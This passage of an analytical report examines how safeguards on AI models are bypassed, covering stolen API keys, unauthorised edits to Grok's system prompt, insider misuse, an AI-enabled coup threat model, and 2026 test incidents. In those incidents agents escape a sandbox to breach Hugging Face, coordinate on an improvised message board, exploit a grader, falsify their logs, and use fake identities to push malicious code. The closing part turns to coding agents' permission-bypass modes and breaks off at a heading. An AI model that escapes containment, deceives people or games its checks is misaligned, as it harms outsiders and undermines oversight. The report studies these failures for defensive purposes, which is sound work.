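Suppose that 39 holders would each cost $10 million to rob and the fortieth would cost $10,000. The average is about $9.75 million, but an attacker can pay $10,000 to rob the weakest holder, and improving security at the other 39 doesn't raise that cost. These figures are invented, and real attackers don't know every holder's defences, so they may pay more than the minimum. But AI agents make the weakest holder easier to find. Cathedral's agents needed only hours once they were looking in the right place.

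A developer may also undercount the parties with access to a restricted model. Anthropic chose about 40 organisations to receive Mythos Preview, but the environment under investigation belonged to one of Anthropic's own vendors. Contractors, cloud hosts and software suppliers can all end up with a way to reach a restricted model without having applied for access.

The provider has trouble noticing the theft because the requests look valid. When Storm-2139 sent a request with a stolen key, Azure checked the key, found that it belonged to a paying customer, and charged that customer.

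Microsoft detected the group because customers' keys were being used to make prohibited images, which a normal business would have no reason to make. This clue would be much weaker with a bypass key. A security firm with permission to write exploits will request them every day, and a thief using its account would send similar requests. The provider would have to rely on other signs, such as an unfamiliar network, unusual hours or a sudden rise in volume, and a patient thief can avoid some of these.

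Customers also have less reason to protect a credential than the public would want. If a key leaks, its owner may face a large bill and some embarrassment. In the Storm-2139 case the worst harm fell on the people in the images, and with a cybersecurity model it would fall on whoever the thief attacked. Customers will probably consider only their own losses when deciding how much to spend on security. Developers can partly correct this by making strict security a condition of access, as some approval programmes do with hardware keys and approved networks. This makes it harder to steal from the least secure holder, whose security matters most because a thief needs only one credential. Developers can also give each holder only the access its work requires, so that the credential that is easiest to steal gives the least access.

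### Revoking a credential and recalling a key

The encryption warning fits these cases well up to this point. Keys leaked, and the party that lost them was often not the one that suffered. But what happens after a leak is different for a hosted AI model than for encrypted data.

Suppose a thief copies a decryption key on March 1, and the owner notices and replaces it on March 8. The new key protects messages from March 8 onwards, but the thief can still read any message encrypted with the old key that they have recorded or can obtain, including messages from years before the theft. They can do this on their own computer at any time, and the owner cannot stop them. Clipper's unit keys carried the same risk.

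Now suppose the thief had copied an API key for a hosted model on the same day. They would have to send the key to the developer's servers with every request, and the servers would reject it from March 8, so the thief would have a week of use. The key also wouldn't let them read what the customer had asked the model in the past, unless the service stores those conversations where the key can open them.

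Revocation worked against Storm-2139. Microsoft invalidated the stolen keys and gave the customers new ones, and it told the court that the misuse would otherwise have continued past September 2024. Replacing a leaked escrow key, by contrast, would not protect traffic already recorded under it, because anyone with the old key and the recordings could still decrypt them.

Microsoft discovered the misuse in late July, but says the group's fraudulent transmissions ran from July 26 to at least September 17, more than seven weeks. The company does not explain the gap in its complaint. It may have needed time to identify every stolen key, since even a key that can be cancelled in minutes keeps working until someone knows it has leaked. Microsoft may also have delayed because cancelling a key without warning can break the customer's own products.

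Revocation also deals with only one credential at a time. Microsoft warned the court that the defendants would probably start again if they obtained more keys. The toolmakers' software did not depend on any particular customer, so when a key was cancelled, they only had to find another.

A developer also cannot take back what the model has already produced. The images of celebrities remain in circulation wherever people saved them, so cancelling the keys did not help the people in them. An exploit written on a stolen account would keep working until someone fixed the flaw it used, and instructions for making a weapon would stay useful indefinitely. For the most dangerous requests, a single successful answer might be enough to enable serious harm, and how soon the developer cancelled the credential afterwards would hardly matter.

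The AI equivalent of a copied decryption key is a copy of the model's weights. A thief with the weights could use them as freely as those of an open-weight model, and cancelling accounts would not affect that copy. Anthropic says that Cathedral never reached its weights, and according to the published accounts, neither Storm-2139 nor the Discord group obtained any. All of them were using, or looking around in, systems whose owners could still shut them out.

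## Insider misuse: the unauthorised changes to Grok

An AI company's staff already have credentials, so they do not need to steal them. In February and May 2025, someone changed the instructions of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, without the company's approval. xAI blamed an employee for the first change and did not say who made the second.

Both changes were to Grok's system prompt. xAI itself runs Grok on X, Musk's social network, so one edit can alter the answers every user there gets. Anyone with access to the prompt can add a sentence in a minute, whereas training new behaviour into a model can take weeks.

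### February 2025: sources critical of Musk and Trump

Within about a week of Grok 3's release, users on X noticed a new line in its search instructions that told it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, said an employee had added the line without asking anyone at the company, thinking it would help. The employee had come from OpenAI and, according to Babuschkin, hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet".

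If that account is right, one person acting alone could change the live prompt. Babuschkin did not mention any review that the employee had evaded, so xAI may not have required one. He said the company removed the line as soon as people pointed it out, but he did not say when it was added, so it is unclear how long it was in place. When *Fortune* put the question to Grok for Nolan's article, Grok's reply was that Musk "amplifies disinformation".

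Babuschkin also said that Musk had no part in the change and that "the system is working as it should", because xAI let users see its prompts. Outsiders did find the problem quickly. But The Decoder (2025) pointed out that the prompt included an instruction never to display the prompt itself. Babuschkin described this as a precaution against Grok including the prompt in answers by accident. An employee who wanted to hide a change could have tried to make that instruction stricter.

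According to Babuschkin, the employee was careless rather than disloyal. The change still protected the company's owner from criticism, and users had to rely on the company's explanation of the motive.

### May 2025: South Africa in unrelated conversations

The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. Gizmodo quotes xAI's statement that someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X. For a few hours that Wednesday, the account brought up the conspiracy theory of a "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever people asked it. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that asked about a player's statistics. Grok answered the question, then wrote about attacks on white farmers.

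Users could tell that something was wrong without reading the prompt. *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) reports that when some users asked Grok for the reason, it replied that xAI had told it to accept the theory. *Make The Prompt Public*, an essay by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, reprints Grok's version of the instruction, which required it to present the theory as real "even if the query is unrelated". The group warns that Grok may have invented the wording, since chatbots often give false accounts of themselves.

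xAI explained the incident on Thursday night, more than a day and a half after the change. By then Grok's replies had disappeared from X, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

Neowin (2025) reported that xAI had a review process for prompt changes this time, but whoever made this one got around it. xAI did not name the person. They were probably an employee or contractor, since they could edit the live prompt and avoid the review, but xAI has not confirmed this.

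### What xAI promised and what it kept up

xAI announced three remedies, which IT-Online and Gonzales describe:

- Published prompts. xAI would put Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could review and comment on every change.
- Stricter review. New checks would prevent employees from changing the prompt without approval.
- Round-the-clock monitoring. Staff would watch for bad answers 24 hours a day and respond to those that automated systems missed.

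Anthropic has published the system prompts for its Claude website and phone apps since August 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025). This contradicts Neowin's report that no leading AI company had published such prompts before. The review credited xAI with regularly releasing the full text of its prompts, but found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and three Chinese developers released nothing comparable for their leading models.

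xAI seems to have stopped soon afterwards. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks activity on the GitHub project, showed at the end of May 2026 that nobody had updated the files for six months. It is possible that Grok's prompts did not change in that time, but this is unlikely for a company that had been revising them regularly.

The prompts xAI published were incomplete even while the company was updating them. On July 7, 2025, at about 11 p.m., xAI installed a software update that restored some of Grok's old instructions. The chatbot then posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. The update ran for 16 hours before xAI took the bot offline, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI traced the behaviour to a few lines, including one that told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct".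 Willison found in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line had never appeared in the published prompts. xAI was updating them by hand, and he urged it to publish each new prompt automatically.

The July failure also casts doubt on the monitoring. xAI said it noticed the bad replies on the morning of July 8 and began investigating immediately. By its own timeline, the update stayed live until about 3 p.m., so the bot kept running for around three hours or more after staff knew. It is not publicly known whether the promised team existed by then, or exists now.

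### Whether the remedies would have caught the changes

Publishing the prompts would have added little in February, when users could already see the instructions. In May, it might not have revealed the change. A person who avoids the review of a live prompt has no reason to copy the change into a public file, so anyone checking GitHub would have found the old version. Automatic publication would fix this only if it published the text the model actually receives, because the July instructions came in through other code.

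The European Union's code of practice for AI models asks the companies that sign it to include the system prompt in a report on each model. The report would give investigators an official version to compare with whatever they found, but it would not reveal an unauthorised edit made months later.

A mandatory review would probably have stopped both changes if the software had blocked any edit that a second person had not approved. A written rule was not enough, since xAI already had a review process in May and it could be bypassed. Monitoring could not have prevented either change, but it might have helped xAI reverse the May change sooner, since that one began when most of its California staff were presumably asleep.

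These measures do little about a change that the company wants. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, describes an instruction from July 2025, added by xAI itself, that told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased. A few days later, Musk wrote that he had "spent several hours" trying to fix Grok's politics through the system prompt, according to Maginative (2025). He may have followed the company's review process, but it is hard for a reviewer to refuse the owner they work for. Publication is more useful against changes made by the company's leaders because it lets people outside the company object.

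### Visible and private misuse

The unauthorised changes to Grok altered what every user saw, so millions of people could notice them. An employee might also misuse a model privately, for example by using a version without safeguards to plan a fraud or break into a rival's network. This would not affect other users' answers, so the public would see nothing unusual. Someone could discover the misuse only by reading the company's own records, if the company keeps them.

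In May, a single answer about baseball was enough to reveal a change to Grok, but some changes are hard to detect even though they reach every user. The AI Futures Project argues that public prompts expose only crude manipulation, because a patient company could train a bias into the model instead. It imagines a later Grok that steers users towards favourable opinions of Musk in ways that seem natural. If such training raised the share of favourable answers from 50% to 52%, a tester would need about 9,800 answers from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

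There are no good figures on private misuse at AI companies, but the NSA has published some on its own staff, who also use a powerful tool in secret and have a legitimate reason to be logged in. Replying to Senator Charles Grassley in September 2013, the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013) said it had confirmed 12 cases of deliberate misuse of the agency's interception systems since the start of 2003. Most involved spying on a partner, a former partner or someone the employee had met socially.

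| How the case came to light | Cases | Time from first misuse to discovery |
|---|---|---|
| The person admitted it, or a lie-detector test revealed it | 5 | From the same year to seven years; one case has no dates |
| Someone checked the system's audit logs | 4 | Four days in one case, the same year in the others |
| A colleague passed on a victim's suspicion | 1 | About five years |
| Not stated | 2 | Unclear |

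An employee posted abroad was able to intercept calls on nine phone numbers belonging to foreign women for about five years, from about 1998 to 2003. The interception ended when one of the women, a US government employee with whom he was having a relationship, told a colleague she thought he was listening to her calls. In another case, a man looked up six email addresses of a former girlfriend on his first day with access, and a check of the logs found the searches four days later.

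Automatic controls helped a little. One employee tried to look up his own home number and his girlfriend's. The system blocked the search for his number because it belonged to an American, but it let him see the call records of his girlfriend, a foreigner.

Log checks found misuse much faster than most other methods. The letter mentions audits in four cases, but the Center for Public Integrity counted only two in which the letter clearly attributed the discovery to an audit or other internal check. An audit may find a suspicious search within months or miss it entirely, and the letter could include only the searches that were found, so these cases don't show that audits catch most misuse.

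For the same reason, 12 is a minimum. Five cases are known because the person confessed or took a lie-detector test, so colleagues who kept quiet and passed their tests would be missing from the count. The letter also leaves out two investigations that were still open and an allegation under review. Techdirt's *Details Reveal NSA Track Record Of Flagrant Abuse* (2013) argued that there were probably many more, and noted that President Obama had earlier cited the absence of deliberate abuse as proof that the safeguards worked. If the agency discovers a fraction d of all cases, the true number is

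N = 12 / d

N would be 24 if d were one half and 120 if d were one tenth, but the letter gives no way to estimate d.

Punishment was often light. Associated Press' *NSA watchdog details surveillance misuse* (2013) reported that nearly all the workers were able to retire before being punished. The letter gives lower figures, with two retiring and five resigning before the agency could discipline them. The other five received penalties ranging from a written reprimand to a loss of rank and pay. The letter mentions no prosecutions.

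An AI developer may be better or worse than the NSA at detecting misuse by its staff. It can store every request its staff send to a model and use another model to search those records for signs of misuse. But a request to write an exploit or plan a deception may be part of a safety researcher's normal work, whereas an NSA analyst seldom has a good reason to look up a girlfriend. A senior engineer may also be able to switch off or edit the logs, or copy the model to a machine that doesn't keep any.

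### "AI-Enabled Coups"

The harm from private misuse depends on what the tool can do. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines whether a few insiders could take over a country using AI that is more capable than people at most tasks. Davidson is a senior research fellow at Forethought, an institute for AI strategy (Filan, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, 2025).

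Anyone who wants to seize power today needs help from many people. Soldiers have to obey orders, officials have to keep offices running, and any of them can refuse or warn others. Davidson and his coauthors argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle in three ways. A head of state or military commander could replace people with AI systems that obey only them. The head of an AI company could build secretly loyal systems that behave normally in tests and later act on that person's behalf. A small group could have exclusive use of AI with superhuman skill in hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design.

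Exclusive use is closest to the bypasses that AI developers already have. It could lead to a coup roughly as follows:

1. A developer trains a model much stronger than any rival's. For a time only its staff can use it, and they have a version without refusals.
2. A few senior people gain control of that version and of the computers needed to run many copies. They now have the equivalent of a large expert workforce that won't object or talk to journalists.
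3. They use it privately to gain money, influence and access to other organisations' computers. They may also use it to speed up AI research, which extends their lead.
4. They build secret loyalties into systems that the armed forces or government later adopt, or gain enough power to manage without them.
5. They take control before other institutions understand what has happened.

The February change to Grok resembled a secret loyalty, though it was very crude and harmless. It made a system that served the public protect its owner, and it failed because users could read the instruction in plain text. A loyalty trained into the weights would be much harder to find.

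Davidson and his coauthors propose that developers write rules against using AI to seize power, enforce them on their own leaders, and audit models for secret loyalties. They also want developers to share their strongest systems with several parties, so that nobody has sole use of them. They say governments should limit their own use of AI, supervise the leading developers, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

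The AI Futures Project wants companies to publish the document that sets out the values they train into a model. Readers could then see whether it tells the model to follow the chief executive's orders even when they are illegal. A company might publish one document and use another, but the organisation expects fraud law and payments to whistleblowers to deter this. Both depend on someone who knows about the deception being willing to report it, and there may be no such person if very few people know.

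One of several serious objections to the coup argument is that it depends on AI powerful enough to replace a great many people, and on armies and governments giving it real authority. Countries could keep people in charge of weapons and communications, which would make a coup much harder, although competition with other states may push governments to automate anyway.

Rival developers are another obstacle. If several companies have models of similar strength, a group inside one of them has no decisive advantage, and the others can help defend against it. The danger is therefore greatest if one company pulls far ahead, but people disagree about how likely that is. Automated AI research could widen a small lead, but leaks, hiring and published research tend to narrow it.

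The remedies may also create new risks, because each additional party with access is another possible source of leaks. If a developer gave ten institutions a model without safeguards, its own staff would find it harder to stage a coup, but the model would be easier to steal. Sharing a version that keeps most of its safeguards, or giving the institutions supervised access on the developer's servers, would reduce the risk of theft.

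The danger of people using AI to seize power overlaps with the danger of AI systems seizing it for themselves, though some people worry more about the second and think that rules against human plotters distract from it. Conspirators who replaced their human helpers with AI would have few people left to check what it was doing, so a model with aims of its own would have an unusually good chance to pursue them.

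Enforcement is the hardest problem. A company can train a model to refuse to help with a coup, but the version without refusals would still help, so the company has to control who runs that version. Two-person approval and logs that staff cannot alter would stop an employee acting alone. They would be much less effective against a chief executive who can dismiss the second approver and appoint the people who read the logs, unless someone outside the company also has to approve.

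## Tests run with safeguards off: the Hugging Face and UK AISI incidents

In July 2026, AI models under test attacked companies and people unconnected to the tests, although nobody had told them to. The testers had permission to run the models with safeguards off and were using it as intended, to find out how dangerous the models were.

### Why testers replace safeguards with isolation

Testing a model with classifiers on can understate the danger, because an attacker who found a jailbreak or stole the weights could do far more than the model did in the test. OpenAI therefore runs its cybersecurity tests without the classifiers it uses in its products, to estimate the most each model can do.

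When testers remove safeguards, they rely on isolation instead. They run the model in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that should keep its actions away from the internet and the tester's other systems. The model can then act on dangerous requests that a classifier would have blocked, but the effects should stay inside the sandbox.

This works only if the sandbox can withstand the model inside it. A sandbox is itself software, and these tests are for models that are good at finding flaws in software. The number of attempts matters too. Suppose that each agent, meaning one copy of a model working through a task on its own, has a chance p of getting out. The chance that at least one of N agents gets out is

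P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is one in 10,000 and a test uses 20,000 agents, P is about 86%. The formula treats the agents as independent, so it understates the danger if one agent can tell the others what it has found.

### How OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model of similar size on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require an agent to write a working exploit for a particular software flaw. The agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never planned to release it.

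OpenAI ran the models in this test without its production classifiers or the system prompts that customers' agents receive. According to its first announcement, it had also reduced the models' refusals of hacking requests. The sandbox had no direct connection to the internet, but the agents got around its network controls and broke into Hugging Face's live systems.

OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, gives these dates:

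- May 26: Agents in a training run reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed some of this at around the same time.
- June 27: A monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity in the research network. They traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
- July 5: An internal service had crashed, and staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it.
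- July 7: Cybersecurity tests resumed.
- July 8: Agents reached the internet again.
- July 11 to 13: Agents broke into Hugging Face.
- July 16: Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a breach.
- July 19: Another alert led OpenAI to investigate an ExploitGym run.
- July 20: OpenAI connected its agents to the breach, told Hugging Face and began shutting ExploitGym down. It informed the public the next day.

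The agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. On July 17, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data.

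The monitoring tool correctly raised an alert on June 27, 22 days before OpenAI detected the activity that led it to discover the breach, but the decision that followed was wrong. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It has since changed the default so that staff should pause the activity if they receive a severe alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

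### Tasks that no model could solve

Some of the pressure on the agents came from the test itself. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and ExploitGym's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

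OpenAI had also given some agents far more time to reason than its customers get, and the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to probe the sandbox and join the board. Training had probably made this worse. When OpenAI reviewed the research model's training, it found that the model had sometimes earned rewards by exploiting its surroundings, and had done so more often as training went on.

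OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Checking more carefully that tasks can be solved would remove the first cause. But an outside attacker would also give models tasks that may have no solution, so realistic tests can't avoid such tasks completely.

### What METR and Redwood Research found

OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents went on to join the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents isolated from one another.

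OpenAI wrote that the agents carried out the attack to look for solutions to the tasks. The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had already found a way to produce the flags. But they expected the scorer to check the record of their work and reject a flag obtained by cheating. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed.

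The same mistaken belief led agents to study how to falsify their own records. Wijk and colleagues found minor false entries in about 7% of the records they assessed. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors rely on. These statements are hard to reconcile unless they concern different records. This matters because investigators need reliable records to establish what an agent did.

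Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined it anyway. A few behaved better, including one that called the activity malicious and decided not to take part, according to a paraphrase of its reasoning quoted in the forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*.

### The limits on the outside investigation

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI chose the period they would study, June 26 to July 13, which excluded the events during training in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's investigation process and planned remedies were also out of scope. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it limited the investigators' published report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigators did not see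 OpenAI's own report before it came out and did not check its claims.

A commenter on the forum copy called these terms "extremely restrictive" and criticized OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates US transport accidents, and suggested that the law should require such access for serious incidents.

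Wijk and colleagues were more positive. They wrote that OpenAI had been very forthcoming, had shared over a thousand unredacted records, and had made no important redactions beyond those they noted. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits. They also admitted that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of their drafting and editing choices, though not their conclusions.

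The findings about the agents are fairly well supported because outsiders read the original records. The evidence about OpenAI's staff is weaker because the public has only the company's brief account of why the June 27 run continued. That decision is the most relevant to whether a developer can be trusted to run such tests.

### OpenAI's comparison with production instructions

After the incident, OpenAI measured how much difference some of the missing safeguards would have made. It built a new test of how often a model attacks systems outside its ExploitGym task, and compared two set-ups:

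- the short, general system prompt that OpenAI normally gives research models under test
- the system prompt and surrounding software of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions

In preliminary experiments, the Codex set-up could reduce the tendency to attack outside systems by more than 99%.

This is a large effect, but OpenAI does not state the underlying rates or the number of runs, and "could" may mean that the drop was smaller in other conditions. Because the prompt and the software changed together, the result doesn't show which of them helped.

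The comparison also did not test the classifiers. OpenAI separately claims that they would have flagged the models' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. The assigned work was itself hacking, so leaving the classifiers on would have ruined the measurement. But a model can follow an instruction to stay within the task and still show how well it writes exploits.

So the harm from removing safeguards may have come largely from removing ones that the test could have kept. To establish this, OpenAI would have to show that the models score about as well with the production instructions as without them. Its published comparison covers attacks but not scores, and instructions that make a model more cautious might also lower its scores by making it give up on legitimate approaches.

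A hundredfold reduction might not have prevented the breach either. If it applied evenly, about seven of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack would remain, and agents often copied what a single agent had discovered. This calculation is crude, since the agents encouraged one another and a smaller group might never have formed. But it suggests that a large test can still be unsafe even when instructions make attacks much rarer.

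OpenAI also assessed two safeguards that check agents' behaviour as they work. One, a separate model that reviews agents' risky actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the runs OpenAI tested. The other, a monitor that reads agents' reasoning, has since been deployed. It would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems, though staff would still have had to act on the alert.

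### The UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident later that month. It was running a cybersecurity challenge in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. Between July 25 and 28, some agents acted against real people on the internet.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

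Unlike OpenAI's agents, the agents in AISI's tests did not break out of a sandbox. AISI had deliberately given them internet access, because a human attacker would have it and the agents needed it to download tools. The sandbox protected AISI's own systems, which no agent tried to attack, but not the rest of the internet. AISI had also turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, which it can do as a trusted testing partner. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time but no longer is.

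AISI had considered this risk acceptable with earlier models and admits it did not review the decision quickly enough as models improved. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the intended scope. The prompt does not fully explain what happened, since the agent sometimes went beyond that scope even when it had everything it needed.

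UK AISI reacted much faster than OpenAI. UK AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of July 28, and within an hour it had ended every run and isolated the machines. But it detected the behaviour through general network monitoring, and only after the agents had been contacting people. UK AISI acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the agent from succeeding.

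Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Callahan's *UK AISI Finds Frontier Models Autonomously Chose Deception During Cybersecurity Evaluation* (2026) reports that the sponsors of a US bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, said AISI's findings made it more urgent.

### Whether Mythos 5 knew its targets were real

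During the original run, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated characters in the exercise. If it believed this, the fault might lie mostly with a confusing test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

When a long task produces more text than a model can process at once, the model continues from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let Mythos 5 continue, with another program simulating the results of its actions, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

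With about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With 16, it still attacked in every sample. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. As in OpenAI's comparison, an explicit instruction greatly reduced attacks but did not stop all of them.

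Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably engages in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion lets it continue with the task. For example, it took a sign that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the view that the target was simulated. Such reasoning could also make monitoring less reliable. The researchers report that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed an earlier Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.

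One weakness of this experiment is that the maintainer in the replays really was simulated, so a model that attacked because it had noticed this would not have harmed anyone. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays for this reason, but they think the problem had little effect on the Mythos 5 results.

They also ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios, all with cyber classifiers off, and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

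| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
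| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The classifiers were off for every model, yet the rates ranged from 0% to 60%. Turning them off does not by itself make a model attack outsiders, and the developer's training makes a large difference. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, mostly because it expected to fail, so a more capable model with the same training might go further.

The low rates for Anthropic's newer models may be less reassuring than they look. These models more often raised the possibility that someone was testing their behaviour, whereas Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of samples. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say their data cannot settle the question. GPT-6 Astra's 32%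 is also uncertain, because in 89% of its runs it stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

### How well isolation replaces safeguards

Isolation can also fail because of a simple mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models ran without cyber safeguards, as is usual in such tests. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

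Anthropic found three of these incidents by searching about 141,000 records and announced them on July 30. The search missed a fourth, from January, which went unnoticed until August, when staff found it while preparing records for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe.

These cases make it harder to treat the Hugging Face breach as a one-off. Within a few weeks, two leading developers and a government institute disclosed that models tested with safeguards off had acted against outsiders. Such incidents are a tiny share of all tests, and the harm was limited. But in each case the tester relied on a barrier that was weaker than it thought, or that it had deliberately opened.

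OpenAI now requires high-risk agents to run in stricter sandboxes with two separate layers of network controls, so that a single flaw should not let them out. It is also building tools to halt a whole group of tests at once. UK AISI is adding live monitoring and will have to justify each decision to grant internet access. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the institute's October post, says test environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

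Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI labs can no longer guarantee containment under current systems, and that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents. Stricter isolation also makes a test less realistic. A model without internet access can't download the tools a real attacker would use, so its score may understate the danger the test was meant to measure.

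### A bypass that needed no thief

In these incidents, the systems under test did the damage themselves. Nobody stole a credential for the safeguards-off models, and the staff who ran them did so for legitimate tests. The encryption warning is about a different risk, that an outsider will get hold of the access or someone authorized will misuse it.

A decryption key does nothing until someone uses it, but an AI agent can choose its own steps towards a goal. A developer who removes an agent's safeguards therefore has to protect outsiders from the agent as well as from anyone who might steal access to it. With both encryption and AI, some of the risk falls on people who never agreed to it. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests, and the software maintainer had no part in AISI's.

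Most protections for keys would have made little difference. Hardware keys and identity checks would have let the testers in, because the testers were entitled to access. Requiring a second person to approve each test might not have helped either, because AISI's settings were common practice among testers and an approver would have had little reason to object.

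## Permission overrides in AI coding agents

Specialists were testing the models that broke into Hugging Face. Programmers use similar agents every day to write code on their own computers, and they can switch off the permission prompts that normally appear before a risky step.

### How the prompts work and how users turn them off

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a failing test. The model can read the project's files without approval. When it tries to change a file, run a command or reach the internet, the software shows the programmer the proposed action and waits for approval. Anthropic's *Permission modes* calls this Manual mode.

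OpenAI's agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox. By default it can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands, but it has no network access and must ask before doing anything beyond that. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that their protections ranged from several layers to essentially none.

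Both companies also ship a setting that turns the prompts off, called bypass mode in Claude Code and Full Access in Codex. They do so because prompts make it hard to leave an agent unattended. A programmer who leaves a long task running overnight may find that the agent stopped after ten minutes to ask a question. A sandbox can reduce the questions, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and many tasks need the network. Bypass mode needs no upkeep, but Anthropic calls it "unsafe in most situations", and the command that starts it includes the word "dangerously".

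Every user of a coding agent has this bypass. The agent's developer doesn't vet users, and there is no central key to steal, but any program that can act as the user can also use the bypass. Claude Code limits this risk a little, because rules that forbid particular actions still apply in bypass mode. A project's settings file also can't turn the mode on, so downloading a stranger's project doesn't enable it.

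### Approval fatigue

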